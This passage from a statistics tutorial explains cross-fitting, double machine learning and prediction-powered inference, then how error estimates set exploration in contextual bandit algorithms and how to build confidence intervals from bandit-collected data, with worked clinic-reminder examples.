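In simulations with 100 labels, the benefit of using a model depended on how well the features predicted the outcome. When the features explained all the variation in the outcome, the lower end of the interval had a standard deviation of 0.06 for cross-prediction, 0.10 for a half split and 0.21 for the labelled average. When they explained half of it, the standard deviations were 0.18, 0.28 and 0.19. When they explained none of it, the standard deviations were 0.27, 0.38 and 0.21, so the lower end varied least with the labelled average.

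Zrnic and Candès also tried two shortcuts on the rainforest data. Leaving out the residual correction drastically lowered coverage. Training one model on all the labels and reusing those labels to compute the residuals lowered it less. This drop shrank as labels were added but remained significant.

### When estimating the predictor costs nothing

Cross-fitting makes the estimate unbiased, but a confidence interval also requires the estimate to be approximately normal with a known variance. Several results give conditions under which the variance is, for large samples, the same as if the analyst had known the final predictor in advance.

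In the running example with ten folds, the excess error from training adds 5.9 percent to the residual variance with 50 features and 29 percent with 200. This increase shrinks to zero as labels accumulate if the number of features stays fixed, but not if it grows in proportion to the number of labels.

Zrnic and Candès require the predictions to stabilise around those of an average model, which need not be correct. Lee and Kim require the predictor to converge, at any speed, to the true average outcome given the features. Under this condition, their estimate reaches the lowest large-sample variance possible for any well-behaved estimator. Lee and Kim describe their condition as milder, but for a fixed number of folds it rules out convergence to the wrong function, which Zrnic and Candès allow. Chernozhukov and colleagues (2026) also allow any fixed limit, right or wrong, and extend the result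 to treatment effects in randomised trials and other averages for which the study design supplies the right weights.

They applied their method to a trial that gave 1,000 low-income adults $1,000 a month for three years and another 2,000 adults $50 a month. A language model, Claude Opus 4.6, predicted each person's outcomes from their answers to the initial survey. In each of 500 resamplings, 10 percent of each group had labels. The unadjusted predictions reduced the variance of the estimated effects by 19.6 percent on average over 14 outcomes. Cross-fitted models that combined the predictions with survey answers and other AI-generated features reduced it by 27.6 percent, about the same reduction as 38 percent more labels would give. The nominal 95 percent confidence intervals had average coverage of 94.7 percent. The language model was trained after the trial's results became public, and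 the outcomes were those with significant effects in the full sample, so the gains may be smaller elsewhere.

Cross-fitting may not help in small samples, even though it has no first-order loss. In Lee and Kim's results for the slope, with 500 cases in total, the cross-fitted intervals were wider than those from the labelled average at every number of labels from 50 to 250. They were narrower only in the population of 2,000. These results contradict Lee and Kim's conclusion that cross-fitting consistently outperforms the labelled average.

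Ji, Lei and Zrnic (2026), in *Predictions as Surrogates*, start from a pre-trained model, use cross-fitting to adjust its predictions to the labelled data, and then estimate how much weight to give the adjusted predictions. A weight of zero gives the average of the labelled data alone. In large samples, the result is never less precise than that average, even if the adjustment is poor.

### Double machine learning for treatment effects

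The same correction works for treatment effects. Each patient is labelled only for the outcome under the option they received, treatment or no treatment. The analyst knows each patient's probability of treatment in a trial, but must estimate it with a model in observational data, where sicker patients may be more likely to get the drug.

Double machine learning combines three models in one score per patient. Let f₁(x) and f₀(x) be the predicted outcomes with and without treatment, and p(x) the estimated probability of treatment. A treated patient's score is

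f₁(x) − f₀(x) + (y − f₁(x))/p(x),

and an untreated patient's score is

f₁(x) − f₀(x) − (y − f₀(x))/(1 − p(x)).

The analyst computes the scores by cross-fitting. The average score estimates the treatment effect, and its standard error is the standard deviation of the scores divided by √n. *Double/Debiased/Neyman Machine Learning of Treatment Effects* (Chernozhukov, Chetverikov and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the approach on observational data. Ji and colleagues point out that prediction-powered inference is the special case where every observation has the same known probability of being labeled.

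The method assumes that the features include everything that affects both treatment and outcome, and that every kind of patient has some chance of receiving each treatment. If either assumption is false, cross-fitting cannot fix the problem.

The scores are orthogonal, so small errors in the models have no first-order effect on the expected score. Suppose the average recovery time would be 10 days if everyone were treated. The outcome model predicts 12 days for everyone, and the treatment model estimates the probability of treatment as 0.55 when it is 0.5. Averaging the predictions gives 12 days. Weighting the treated patients' outcomes by the inverse of the estimated probability gives 10 × 0.5/0.55, or about 9.1 days. The combined score gives 12 + (10 − 12) × 0.5/0.55, or about 10.2 days.

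The remaining error is the product of the outcome model's error and the relative error in the treatment probability. If both errors shrink faster than n^(−1/4), their product shrinks faster than the sampling error, which is of order 1/√n. Prediction-powered inference needs no particular speed of convergence for the average because the labelling probability is known, so one of the two errors is zero.

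Orthogonality removes the average first-order effect of the models' errors, and cross-fitting keeps the remaining random part small. For a fixed model, this part is an average of mean-zero terms over the held-out fold. Its size is about the model's error divided by the square root of the fold size, so it becomes negligible next to the sampling error as the model's error shrinks. The random parts from different folds are correlated because the models share training data, but their total is still negligible if each one is. The correlation does matter when the main term in the estimate's error also vanishes, as it did in the comparisons of nearly equal models.

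Ahrens, Chernozhukov and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to Double/Debiased Machine Learning*, say that no known method reaches the required speed for an unrestricted function of many features, and that the guarantees for forests and neural networks often do not cover standard software settings. They also found that reasonable choices of learner could lead to different conclusions from the same data.

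Jacob (2020), in *Cross-Fitting and Averaging for Machine Learning Estimation of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects*, simulated twelve schemes for estimating how treatment effects vary between people and found that accuracy depended heavily on the scheme. Among the schemes that split the data, the most accurate was to cross-fit repeatedly with new random folds and take the median of the estimates.

### Stable learners that need no splitting

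*Debiased Machine Learning without Sample-Splitting for Stable Estimators* (Chen, Syrgkanis and Austern, 2022) proves that orthogonal scores can give valid intervals even if the same data are used to train the models and compute the scores. The models must still converge faster than n^(−1/4), and replacing one training observation must change their predictions by less than order 1/√n. The stability condition for cross-validation intervals is on the same scale, since it requires the squared change in the loss to shrink faster than 1/n. The paper also gives an example in which the change is exactly of order 1/√n and the proof's key step fails, so the condition cannot be relaxed in general.

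Bagging satisfies the condition if the subsamples are small enough and there are many of them. A bagged model averages many models, each trained on a random subsample of m of the n observations, so each observation affects only about a share m/n of the models. This share is smaller than 1/√n if m is smaller than √n, which is about 32 for 1,000 observations.

Small subsamples make each model less accurate, so the two requirements conflict. For bagged nearest-neighbour predictions, Chen and colleagues can guarantee both only if the features effectively have fewer than two dimensions.

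They simulated a continuous treatment whose effect is the same for everyone. The analyst predicts both the treatment and the outcome from the other features, then regresses the outcome residuals on the treatment residuals. The slope estimates the effect. This table gives the coverage of nominal 95% intervals in 1,000 simulated datasets, each with 1,000 observations and one feature, using bagged one-nearest-neighbour models for the predictions.

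| Subsample size | No splitting | Two-fold cross-fitting |
|---|---|---|
| n^0.49, about 30 | 94.6% | 92.2% |
| n^(10/11), about 530 | 88.3% | 84.9% |
| n | 0% | 81.7% |

With small subsamples, coverage was slightly better without splitting, and the advantage was larger when the full sample was also small. With 50 observations, coverage was 91.7 percent without splitting and 86.6 percent with it, probably because each cross-fitted model was trained on only 25 observations. More folds would have reduced this disadvantage of splitting.

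Without splitting, each observation in the last row is its own nearest neighbour, so every residual is zero and the method fails completely. Cross-fitting avoids this but still has poor coverage, for two reasons. The model's error never shrinks, because a single neighbour's outcome is as noisy as the observation's own. Also, two observations in different folds that are each other's nearest neighbours contribute nearly the same product of residuals, but the usual standard error treats the two products as independent.

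With some learners, the analyst can reuse labels and correct the standard error instead. In kernel ridge regression, the weight of each outcome in each prediction is known, so Lee and Kim can calculate the missing variance from a single fit. With 250 labels on the wave, the corrected interval had an average length of 0.76 and 94.6 percent coverage, compared with 0.80 and 95.1 percent for cross-fitting. With 50 labels, the corrected interval's coverage was 90.7 percent. The analyst has to derive a separate correction for each kind of learner and each target.

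### When cross-fitting gains little

A single split is nearly as good as cross-fitting when there are many labels relative to what the model must learn. With 100,000 labels and 50 features, the best single split according to the formula uses only about 2,200 labels for training. The interval is then about 2 percent wider than with cross-fitting, ignoring the uncertainty from the unlabelled cases, and the analyst fits one model instead of ten.

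If the model was trained on other data, no split is necessary because every label can be used to compute a residual. In the cash-transfer study, estimating one scaling factor per group for the language model's predictions raised the average variance reduction only from 19.6 to 21.0 percent.

Cross-fitting can also make little difference to predictions. Schultz, Stephan and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Forecasting for Pricing*, forecast demand for about 4,500 simulated fashion items with a version of double machine learning. At discounts different from those the simulated shop would have chosen, the mean absolute error was 12.4 both with two-fold cross-fitting and without splitting. The error in the estimated effect of price was 25.0 with cross-fitting and 22.9 without, a difference within the variation between runs. However, they did not measure the coverage of intervals, and Lee and Kim's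 simulations show that reusing labels can give accurate estimates with misleading intervals. With 100 labels on the wave, reusing them gave a slightly lower typical error than cross-fitting (0.28 against 0.30), but coverage was 84.4 percent, compared with 93.7 percent for cross-fitting.

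## How the error estimate sets exploration in a contextual bandit

In the tasks so far, the analyst already had the data and only had to decide how to divide it. In a contextual bandit, an algorithm repeatedly chooses among several actions and sees the reward only for the action it chose. Its estimate of the model's error therefore affects which data it collects next.

Suppose a clinic can send each patient one of five appointment reminders. For each patient, the algorithm does the following:

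1. It looks at the patient's features, which bandit researchers call the context.
2. It chooses one of the five reminders.
3. It records the reward, which is 1 if the patient attends and 0 otherwise.

Nobody finds out whether the patient would have attended after a different reminder. The regret is the total expected reward lost by not always choosing the best action for each context. If the best reminder gives a patient a 60 percent chance of attending and the chosen one gives 40 percent, that patient adds 0.2 to the regret.

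A common approach is to train a reward model, a regression that predicts each action's reward from the context. A greedy algorithm always chooses the action with the highest prediction. If a good reminder happens to do badly at first, the greedy algorithm may stop sending it and never discover the mistake. To avoid this, the algorithm needs exploration, which means sometimes choosing an action that looks worse to learn about it.

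The simplest form of exploration is to pick an action at random in a fixed share of rounds. This tries clearly bad actions as often as nearly optimal ones. Over T rounds, its worst-case regret grows like T^(2/3), while the best methods achieve √T. For a million rounds, these are 10,000 and 1,000, ignoring constants.

### Inverse gap weighting

Naoki Abe and Philip Long proposed a better rule in 1999, now known as inverse gap weighting. The algorithm first finds the preferred action, the one with the highest predicted reward. With K actions, each of the others gets probability

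1/(K + γ × predicted gap),

where the predicted gap is the difference between its predicted reward and the preferred action's. The preferred action gets the remaining probability. The parameter γ controls exploration. At γ = 0 all actions are equally likely, and as γ grows the algorithm becomes greedy. With five actions, a non-preferred action has these chances of selection.

| Predicted gap | γ = 10 | γ = 100 | γ = 1,000 |
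|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 19.2% | 14.3% | 4.0% |
| 0.2 | 14.3% | 4.0% | 0.5% |
| 0.5 | 10.0% | 1.8% | 0.2% |

### How regret depends on the model's error

The best value of γ depends on how accurate the reward model is. Consider one patient, and let E be the model's mean squared error in predicting the expected rewards, with each action weighted by its probability of selection. The patient's expected regret is the sum of three parts:

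- **Exploration.** This is the loss from choosing non-preferred actions if the model were right. Each of the K − 1 non-preferred actions contributes gap/(K + γ × gap), which is less than 1/γ.
- **Overvalued choices.** This is the average amount by which the model overestimates the actions it chooses. It is at most √E, which is never more than γE/4 + 1/γ.
- **An undervalued best action.** This is the amount by which the best action's true reward exceeds the preferred action's predicted reward. The model could badly undervalue an action that it rarely chooses without raising E much. Inverse gap weighting limits the damage, because an action's probability can be very small only if its predicted gap is large, and the gap is subtracted from the model's error in this part. The result is at most γE/4 + K/γ.

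Adding the three parts gives

regret ≤ 2K/γ + γE/2.

With a small γ, the algorithm explores too often, while a large γ increases the regret from the model's errors. The regret bound is lowest at γ = 2√(K/E), where it equals 2√(KE). The best γ and the regret bound therefore both depend on the model's error.

E is the reward model's excess error, averaged over patients, on the data the algorithm collects. Holdout and cross-validation are meant to measure the same quantity. The algorithm doesn't need a confidence interval for each patient's expected reward, which flexible learners usually can't provide.

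Simchi-Levi and Xu (2020), in *Bypassing the Monster*, use this rule in an algorithm called FALCON+. It runs in epochs, often each twice as long as the last, and keeps the model and γ fixed within an epoch. At the start of an epoch, it trains a new model and sets

γ = ½√(K/bound),

where the bound is an upper limit on the model's excess error that holds with high probability. This γ is a quarter of the value that minimises the inequality above. More caution is reasonable because the model learned from the previous epoch, when the actions had different probabilities. Simchi-Levi and Xu proved that the total regret over T rounds is typically of order T × √(K × bound), which is the best possible rate if the regression method is itself the best possible.

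### The cost of splitting an epoch

Suppose all patients respond alike, so the clinic's reward model consists of five attendance rates. A 0-or-1 reward has a variance of at most 0.25, so a rate estimated from nₐ patients has an expected squared error of at most 0.25/nₐ. Weighting the five errors by the share of patients who got each reminder gives at most 1.25/n for n patients in total. For 10,000 patients this is 0.000125, and treating it as the bound gives γ = ½√(5/0.000125) = 100.

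If the algorithm holds out half the epoch to check the model, it trains on the other 5,000 patients, so the bound doubles and γ falls by a factor of √2 to 71. The next table assumes that the other four reminders are each 0.2 worse than the preferred one and that the model predicts this difference correctly.

| Share of the epoch used for training | Bound | γ | Patients sent a non-preferred reminder | Appointments lost per 10,000 patients |
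|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.000125 | 100 | 16.0% | 320 |
| Nine tenths | 0.000139 | 95 | 16.7% | 334 |
| One half | 0.000250 | 71 | 20.9% | 418 |
| One third | 0.000375 | 58 | 24.2% | 483 |

Holding out half the epoch raises exploration from 16 to 21 percent of rounds and loses about 98 more appointments per 10,000 patients. Each model in ten-fold cross-fitting trains on nine-tenths of the epoch, so cross-fitting would lose only 14 more, as the nine-tenths row shows. Cross-fitting is valid within an epoch because the rule for choosing actions stays fixed and the rounds are independent.

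In the running example with 200 features, a half split multiplies the excess error by 2.7 instead of 2. The same 2.7-fold increase here would reduce γ from 100 to 61 and raise exploration to 23 percent.

### Why held-out loss cannot set γ directly

The bound in these examples came from a formula, but no reliable formula exists for neural networks or boosted trees. The obvious alternative is to measure the error on held-out data. However, *Towards Costless Model Selection in Contextual Bandits* (Krishnamurthy, Propp and Athey, 2024) points out that the held-out squared loss includes both the model's excess error and the noise in the rewards, and the amount of noise is unknown.

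In the running example with 50 features, the excess error is 0.059, while the ten-fold cross-validation interval has a half-width of 0.093. Even if the analyst knew that the noise variance was exactly 1 and subtracted it, the estimated excess error would be zero or negative in about 11 percent of datasets, which would make γ infinite. Using the upper end of the interval, 0.152, is safer but overstates the excess error by a factor of 2.6.

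More data makes the problem worse, because the excess error shrinks roughly like 1/n but the interval's width shrinks only like 1/√n. With 10,000 observations, the excess error is 0.0056 and the interval's half-width is 0.028. In the clinic, the excess error is 0.000125, and the 95% interval for the loss on 10,000 patients has a half-width of about 0.0019, roughly 15 times the excess error.

Comparing two models on the same data cancels most of the noise, but it only shows which is better. If both models make the same mistake, the comparison will not reveal it.

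### When the bound is too small

An error estimate that is too low makes γ too large, and the algorithm explores too little. Later data may not correct the estimate quickly, because the algorithm rarely takes the actions that would reveal the mistake.

Suppose that 5 percent of the clinic's patients are under 25, and that one reminder gives these patients a 65 percent chance of attending. The model predicts 40 percent for this reminder and 60 percent for its preferred one, so the predicted gap is 0.2. With γ = 100, the algorithm sends the better reminder to 4 percent of young patients, or 20 of the next 10,000 patients. If the bound is 100 times too small, γ is 1,000 and two or three young patients receive it. Reaching 20 young patients would then take about 82,000 patients in total.

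Less exploration also lowers the measured error, even though the model is equally wrong. The model's mistake of 0.25 on this reminder adds 0.25² × 0.05 × 0.04 = 0.000125 to the average squared error when γ is 100, but only 0.000015 when γ is 1,000, because the second dataset contains fewer rounds in which the mistake is measured. An algorithm that recomputed γ from the smaller error would then explore even less.

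The losses from too little exploration can go undetected, while the number of rounds lost to too much is predictable. This is a reason to err towards a larger error bound, at least until a second source of evidence supports a smaller one.

### Bounds from theory

FALCON, the version of the algorithm for a finite list of candidate reward models, avoids measuring the error at all. Simchi-Levi and Xu assume that one of the candidates is correct, which researchers call realisability. The error of the best-fitting candidate then shrinks at a known rate, and the algorithm sets

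γ = (1/30) × √(K × τ/log(|F| × log τ × m/δ)),

where τ is the number of past rounds, |F| the number of candidates, m the number of the epoch and δ the allowed probability of failure. The regret is then of order √(K × T × log(|F| log T/δ)), which nearly matches the lowest possible for any algorithm. The model needs few refits. With doubling epochs, a million rounds take 20 epochs. If the analyst knows the number of rounds in advance, five are enough, ending after about 2,000, 63,000, 356,000, 843,000 and 1,000,000 rounds.

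The constants in the proof are very conservative. For five actions, 1,000 candidate models, δ = 0.05 and 8,192 past rounds, the formula gives γ = 1.8. With gaps of 0.2, the algorithm would choose a non-preferred action in 75 percent of rounds, only slightly less than the 80 percent expected from choosing uniformly at random. γ would reach 100 only after almost 30 million rounds. In practice, analysts therefore tune the constant, and the guarantee no longer applies to the tuned value.

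FALCON+ accepts any regression method, but the analyst must supply a valid bound on the method's error. Li, de Queiroz Casanova and colleagues (2025), in *RIE-Greedy*, object that such bounds are hard to obtain in practice, and that a poor choice can make the algorithm purely greedy or purely random. They also criticise FALCON+ for training only on the most recent epoch. Simchi-Levi and Xu do this because their assumption about the regression method requires independent observations, and the rule for choosing actions changes between epochs. With doubling epochs, the last epoch contains about half of all past data, so FALCON+ trains on about as much data as it would with a half split, even though it holds nothing out.

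*Instance-Dependent Complexity of Contextual Bandits and Reinforcement Learning* (Foster, Rakhlin and colleagues, 2020) introduces AdaCB, an algorithm that explores less on easy problems. It does this by setting γ, which the bandit literature calls the learning rate, from the data. AdaCB is designed for cases where the best action beats every other by at least some gap in every context, and it does not need to know the gap. For 1,000 candidate models, five actions, a gap of 0.2 and a million rounds, the general √T rate gives a regret of about 5,900, ignoring constants and logarithms of T. On favourable problems, AdaCB's rate gives about 170.

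A problem is favourable if the nearly optimal rules disagree with the best rule only on a small, shared part of the contexts. Otherwise the gap may not help, and for some lists of models every algorithm's regret is at least of order |F| divided by the gap, which is 5,000 here. AdaCB keeps the general √T guarantee in such cases. In experiments, it typically did better than other methods on problems that were hard to explore.

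### When no candidate model is right

These bounds allow for noise in the training data but not for a model that cannot represent the true relationship, such as a linear model of a curve. If the best available model is off by up to ε, then in Simchi-Levi and Xu's analysis this error adds regret of order ε√K per round, where K is the number of actions. For ε = 0.01 and five actions, that is about 0.022 per round, up to a constant factor, and more data does not reduce it. The bound can include ε if it is known, but it usually isn't.

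Foster, Gentile and colleagues (2021), in *Adapting to Misspecification in Contextual Bandits*, note that estimating ε appears to require knowing the true expected rewards. They avoid estimating it by running several copies of the algorithm and learning from the rewards how to combine the copies. This achieves the best possible dependence on ε without holding out any data, though the algorithm must use some rounds on copies that turn out to be poorly tuned.

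Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2024) instead test the bound on held-out data. Their algorithm, Mod-IGW, takes a list of model classes ordered from simple to complex, at least one of which must contain the true reward function. Simple classes need less data to estimate, so they justify a larger γ. Mod-IGW starts with the γ of the simplest class, and after each epoch it proceeds as follows:

1. Divide the epoch's data into two halves and train a reward model on the first.
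2. Take many candidate policies, which are rules that assign an action to every context. For each policy, average the model's predicted rewards over the held-out contexts.
3. Estimate the same policy's average reward from the held-out rewards. Use only the rounds in which the algorithm happened to choose the policy's action, and weight each reward by the inverse of the probability of that choice.
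4. If the two estimates differ by more than the theory allows for the current γ, switch to the γ of a more complex class.

Two further checks compare the predictions of models from different classes and different epochs.

The test avoids the noise problem because noise averages out of a mean reward but not out of a squared loss. Suppose the clinic's algorithm sent a particular reminder to 4 percent of patients, and the model misjudges the attendance rate for that reminder by 0.09. On 5,000 held-out patients, the rate estimated from the rewards has a standard error of about 0.044, so the mistake is about two standard errors. The same mistake raises the squared loss by 0.0003, less than a quarter of the loss's standard error.

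Testing more policies creates more chances of a false alarm and requires more exploration data.

The split also makes Mod-IGW explore more. Mod-IGW sets γ = √(K/(8 × rate)), where the rate is the theoretical error for half an epoch's data. For the same rate function, this γ is half of FALCON+'s. One factor of √2 comes from the split, and the other from allowing the model's bias to be as large as its variance. If FALCON+ used γ = 100 in the clinic, Mod-IGW would use 50 and explore in 27 percent of rounds instead of 16 percent.

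When the test finds a problem, the algorithm has probably been exploring too little for some time. Earlier methods typically restart from scratch. Mod-IGW keeps its data-collecting rule running but stops lengthening the epochs for a while, which also stops γ from growing. The algorithm then explores the neglected actions a little better with each new model, and the factor by which it falls short drops to its square root each epoch. If the old γ was 16 times the new one, this factor goes from 16 to 4 to 2, after which the epochs lengthen again.

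Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2024) proved that, ignoring logarithmic factors, the regret is as low as if the analyst had known the simplest correct class in advance. The proof assumes that the classes grow gradually in complexity and that each step up improves the best policy by no more than the last one did. The algorithm can take on the order of K × d/β² rounds to detect a wrong class, where K is the number of actions, d is the complexity of the class and β is the reward that its best policy gives up. For five actions, d = 10 and β = 0.05, this is 20,000 rounds, ignoring constants.

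### Conformal arm sets

*Proportional Response* (Krishnamurthy, Athey and colleagues, 2023) uses a similar test but divides each epoch into three equal parts. The algorithm trains the reward model on one part, measures how many actions still look competitive on another, and tests the model on the last. The model therefore trains on a third of the latest epoch, or about a sixth of all data so far. If the model fails the test, the algorithm stops updating its exploration rule for the rest of the experiment.

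Instead of inverse gap weighting, the algorithm uses conformal arm sets ("arm" means action). The set for a context contains every action whose predicted gap is at most b/ζ, where b is an upper bound on the best policy's average predicted gap. With high probability, the set contains the best policy's action in at least a fraction 1 − ζ of contexts, because if the average gap is at most b, at most a fraction ζ of contexts can have a gap above b/ζ. The algorithm also takes the intersection of the sets from all earlier epochs, using a smaller ζ for each.

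To choose an action, the algorithm draws a random value of ζ and picks at random from the corresponding set. When ζ is small, the set is large and probably contains the best action. As ζ grows, the set shrinks, so the algorithm tests fewer actions more often but is more likely to leave out the best one.

Like the guarantee of conformal prediction, this one holds on average over contexts, not in each one. But a conformal prediction interval must contain a patient's noisy outcome, whereas an arm set only has to contain the best action, which is fixed once the context is known. Arm sets can therefore shrink to a single action as the model improves, however noisy the rewards are. Unlike split conformal prediction, they depend on a valid error bound.

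The published constants are again cautious. The sets use b = 20 × √(α × bound), where α starts at 3K. For five actions and a bound of 0.000125, b is 0.87, and ζ is at most one half. The sets therefore include every action with a gap of up to 1.7, so they exclude no actions when rewards lie between 0 and 1.

This method aims to find a good final policy as well as earn rewards during the experiment. Simple regret is the shortfall of the final policy, and cumulative regret is the total loss during the experiment. A parameter ω between 1 and K sets the balance between the two. At ω = 5, the guarantee for simple regret improves by a factor of up to √5, or about 2.2, on problems with a clearly best action, while the guarantee for cumulative regret worsens by up to the same factor. Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2023) proved that no algorithm can avoid this trade-off entirely.

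### Prediction intervals for each action

Split conformal prediction can also guide a bandit's choice of actions. The simplest conformal bandit reserves some of each action's rounds as a calibration set, builds a prediction interval for each action's reward, and chooses the action whose interval has the highest upper end.

Setting aside calibration cases forces extra exploration when each action has few rounds. Until an action has at least 9 calibration cases for a 90% interval, or 99 for a 99% interval, its interval is infinitely long and the algorithm has to keep choosing it. If half of each action's rounds go to calibration, the clinic must send every reminder at least 18 times for 90% intervals and 198 times for 99%. If four reminders are each 0.2 worse than the best, the clinic loses about 14 appointments with 90% intervals and 158 with 99%.

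Intervals from such small calibration sets are also unreliable. If the algorithm chose a reminder in 4% of the first 1,000 rounds, that leaves about 40 rounds of data on it, 20 of them for calibration. The coverage of its 90% interval has a standard deviation of 6 percentage points across calibration sets of that size. Pooling the residuals of all actions gives a larger calibration set, but most of it comes from the preferred action, so the intervals may be too short for an action with noisier rewards.

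The calibration cases are also atypical, since they come from contexts in which the algorithm chose the action, often because its predicted reward was high. Unless the analyst weights them by the inverse of their selection probabilities, they provide little information about contexts in which the action looked poor.

Prediction intervals also stay wide when rewards are noisy, however much data arrives. Suppose one action's rewards average 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and another's average 0.4 with a standard deviation of 0.3. If both are roughly normal, the upper ends of their 90% intervals are about 0.66 and 0.89. The algorithm would choose the worse action forever because its rewards are noisier. Confidence intervals for the average rewards would eventually show which action is better.

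### Exploration from random validation splits

The methods above use a data split to measure error and then add exploration separately. Li and colleagues observe that a random split can itself produce exploration. They train boosted trees, which add one small tree at a time, and hold out a random validation set to decide when to stop. The algorithm then chooses the action with the highest prediction. A different random split can make training stop earlier or later, which can change the chosen action.

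The analysis covers the simplest case, with two actions and no context. The first tree predicts the same reward for both actions, and the second separates them. The algorithm keeps the second tree only if it lowers the loss on the validation set, which happens when the same action does better in both the training and the validation data. Otherwise, the two actions tie and the algorithm picks one at random.

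Suppose two actions have each been tried in 100 rounds, with average rewards of 0.6 and 0.5. The difference of 0.1 has a standard error of 0.07. With an even random split, the difference in the training half varies around 0.1 across splits, also with a standard deviation of about 0.07. The better-looking action differs between the two halves in about 15 percent of splits, which equals the two-sided p-value for the hypothesis that both actions are equally good. In those splits, each action is chosen half the time, so the overall probability of choosing the worse-looking action is about 7.7 percent.

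Thompson sampling, a classic bandit method, chooses each action with the probability that it is the best one given the data so far. For these data, that probability is nearly the same. In a simulation with true average rewards of 0.55 and 0.45, the two methods had almost identical regret.

The match depends on the even split. With an 80/20 split, the small validation set is noisier and disagrees with the training data in about 24 percent of splits, so the worse-looking action gets 12 percent of choices. With a 90/10 split, that action gets 16 percent. An analyst who changes the validation share to get a better model therefore also changes the amount of exploration, perhaps without noticing. If the code fixes the random seed or the split, this exploration disappears.

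Li and colleagues tested the idea in simulations based on a marketing campaign with about 200,000 emails, 50 possible offers and 113 features. They trained a boosted-tree model on the campaign data and used it to generate the rewards. Each simulation began with 1,000 random choices, followed by epochs of 100 rounds. They compared early stopping against random exploration in a fixed share of rounds and against a variant of FALCON. The variant used inverse gap weighting with γ = c√(Kn), where n is the number of past rounds in use and c was the best value from a grid search.

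| Setting | Result |
|---|---|
| 2 context features, 18 offers | Greedy choice without early stopping did poorly. Early stopping alone helped a lot, but the tuned FALCON variant did better. |
| All 113 features, fixed rewards | All methods did about equally well, including greedy choice without early stopping. |
| All 113 features, rewards that change partway | Models with early stopping adapted faster. Adding explicit exploration helped little or made things worse. |

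With fixed rewards and all 113 features, the variety of contexts probably provided enough exploration on its own, so that experiment can't show which method explores best. The setting with changing rewards is a better test. In that setting, the average model stopped training earlier while the old and new rewards conflicted in its data, then stopped later again once the rewards had settled.

Li and colleagues fitted boosted trees to 1,000 observations and stopped training at different points. Training far past the point of lowest squared error made the predictions clearly worse, but regret barely rose and sometimes fell slightly. This can happen because the regret inequality gives only an upper limit on regret, and a model with a larger error can still rank the actions correctly.

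The evidence for early stopping is promising but narrow. All the simulations with context come from one campaign, and the models that learned the rewards were of the same type as the one that generated them. The theory covers only two actions without context. FALCON's probability rule did better in the small setting only because a grid search chose its constant, and an analyst cannot run that search in a live experiment. The search favored FALCON, but the comparison left out the epoch schedule on which FALCON+'s guarantee depends.

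Li and colleagues recommend starting with very little explicit exploration, so that non-preferred actions get less than 5 or even 2 percent of choices in total. For five actions with gaps of 0.2, γ must be at least 375 for the 5 percent limit and 975 for the 2 percent limit. In the clinic, a γ of 375 would require an error bound 14 times smaller than the one calculated from 10,000 patients. This advice may suit an email campaign with over a hundred features, where varied contexts already provide exploration, but it is risky with few features.

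Relying on validation splits also leaves the probability of each choice unrecorded. Inverse gap weighting computes these probabilities exactly, so the algorithm can store them. A greedy algorithm with early stopping fits one model and chooses one action, so the analyst would have to refit the model on many random splits to estimate the probabilities. Many methods for inference from the collected data need them.

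## Splitting data that a bandit collected

When an experiment ends, the clinic may want a confidence interval for how well one reminder works or how many patients would attend under a new policy. Random folds are safe if observations are independent. Observations from a bandit are independent only within an epoch whose rule stays fixed, because otherwise each choice depends on earlier outcomes. A model trained on later rounds can therefore contain information about an earlier outcome that was not in its training data.

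Suppose the clinic has two reminders, A and B, and half of all patients attend after A. It sends A to the first two patients. If at least one attends, the third patient also gets A. Otherwise, the third gets B. The analyst holds out patient 2 and predicts that patient's outcome with the average outcome of the other patients who got A.

- If patient 2 attended, patient 3 certainly got A. The average covers patients 1 and 3, and its expected value is 0.5.
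- If patient 2 did not attend, patient 3 got A only if patient 1 attended. Half the time, patient 1 attended and the expected average is 0.75. The other half, the only record for A is patient 1's absence, and the average is 0. The expected value is 0.375.

The prediction is higher when patient 2 attended, although patient 2 was not in the training data. The out-of-fold squared loss averages 0.344, but the same model's loss on a new patient would average 0.406. Training on patient 1 alone removes this dependence, because the prediction then averages 0.5 whether or not patient 2 attended.

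The plain average for A over all patients who received it is also biased. Its expected value is 45.8 percent, because the clinic drops A after a bad start and collects no later results that could raise the average. *Adaptive Off-Policy Inference for M-Estimators Under Model Misspecification* (2025) lists this bias, along with unstable variances, among the reasons ordinary intervals fail on bandit data. A sample of three patients exaggerates the effect, but larger experiments can also depend heavily on a few early outcomes.

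### Training only on the past

Sequential splitting scores each round with a model trained only on earlier rounds. The score for round t is

Σₐ g\*(a) × f(a) + [g\*(A)/g(A)] × (reward − f(A)),

where A is the action chosen, f(a) the model's predicted reward for action a, g(a) the bandit's probability of choosing a in that round, and g\*(a) the probability under the policy to be evaluated. All of them may depend on the patient's features. This is the correction used in double machine learning, with known probabilities. Both f and g are fixed before the bandit draws its action, so the expected score equals the new policy's value, however bad the model is.

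The log must contain the probabilities the bandit actually used. To check this, Saco (2026), in *Fixed-Horizon Self-Normalized Inference for Adaptive Experiments*, suggests grouping rounds by recorded probability and comparing each group's average probability with the share of its patients who got the treatment. If the average is 20 percent but 35 percent were treated, the log is probably wrong, though a match does not prove that it is right.

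Sequential splitting fits a new model for almost every round, so 10,000 rounds require 9,999 fits. Saco reduces the number of fits with forward cross-fitting, which divides the rounds into consecutive blocks and fits one model for each block using the blocks before it.

Early models also have little training data. If the running example's 1,000 observations arrived in ten blocks of 100, least squares with 50 features could score blocks two to ten with an average excess error of 0.234, compared with 0.059 for ordinary ten-fold cross-fitting on independent data. With 200 features, it could not score the first three blocks, and its average excess error on the other seven would be 0.745, compared with 0.286. These models make the estimate noisier but do not bias it.

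### When the variance never settles

A confidence interval can be invalid even when the score is unbiased. The score divides by g(A), so its variance is large when the new policy favours an action that the bandit rarely takes. If the probability of reminder B falls from 50 percent to 1 percent, the variance of the correction for B rises about 50-fold. Chance early results affect how fast the probability falls, so the total variance can differ between runs of the experiment. Bibaut, Chambaz and colleagues (2021), in *Post-Contextual-Bandit Inference*, point out that the average score may then not be normally distributed, even if every model uses only past data.

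Their remedy is to divide each score by an estimate of its standard deviation, made from earlier rounds only. Every weighted score then has a variance of about 1, whatever path the bandit took. With σ̂ₜ as the estimate for round t, the 95% interval is

(Σ scoreₜ/σ̂ₜ) ÷ (Σ 1/σ̂ₜ) ± 1.96 × √T ÷ (Σ 1/σ̂ₜ).

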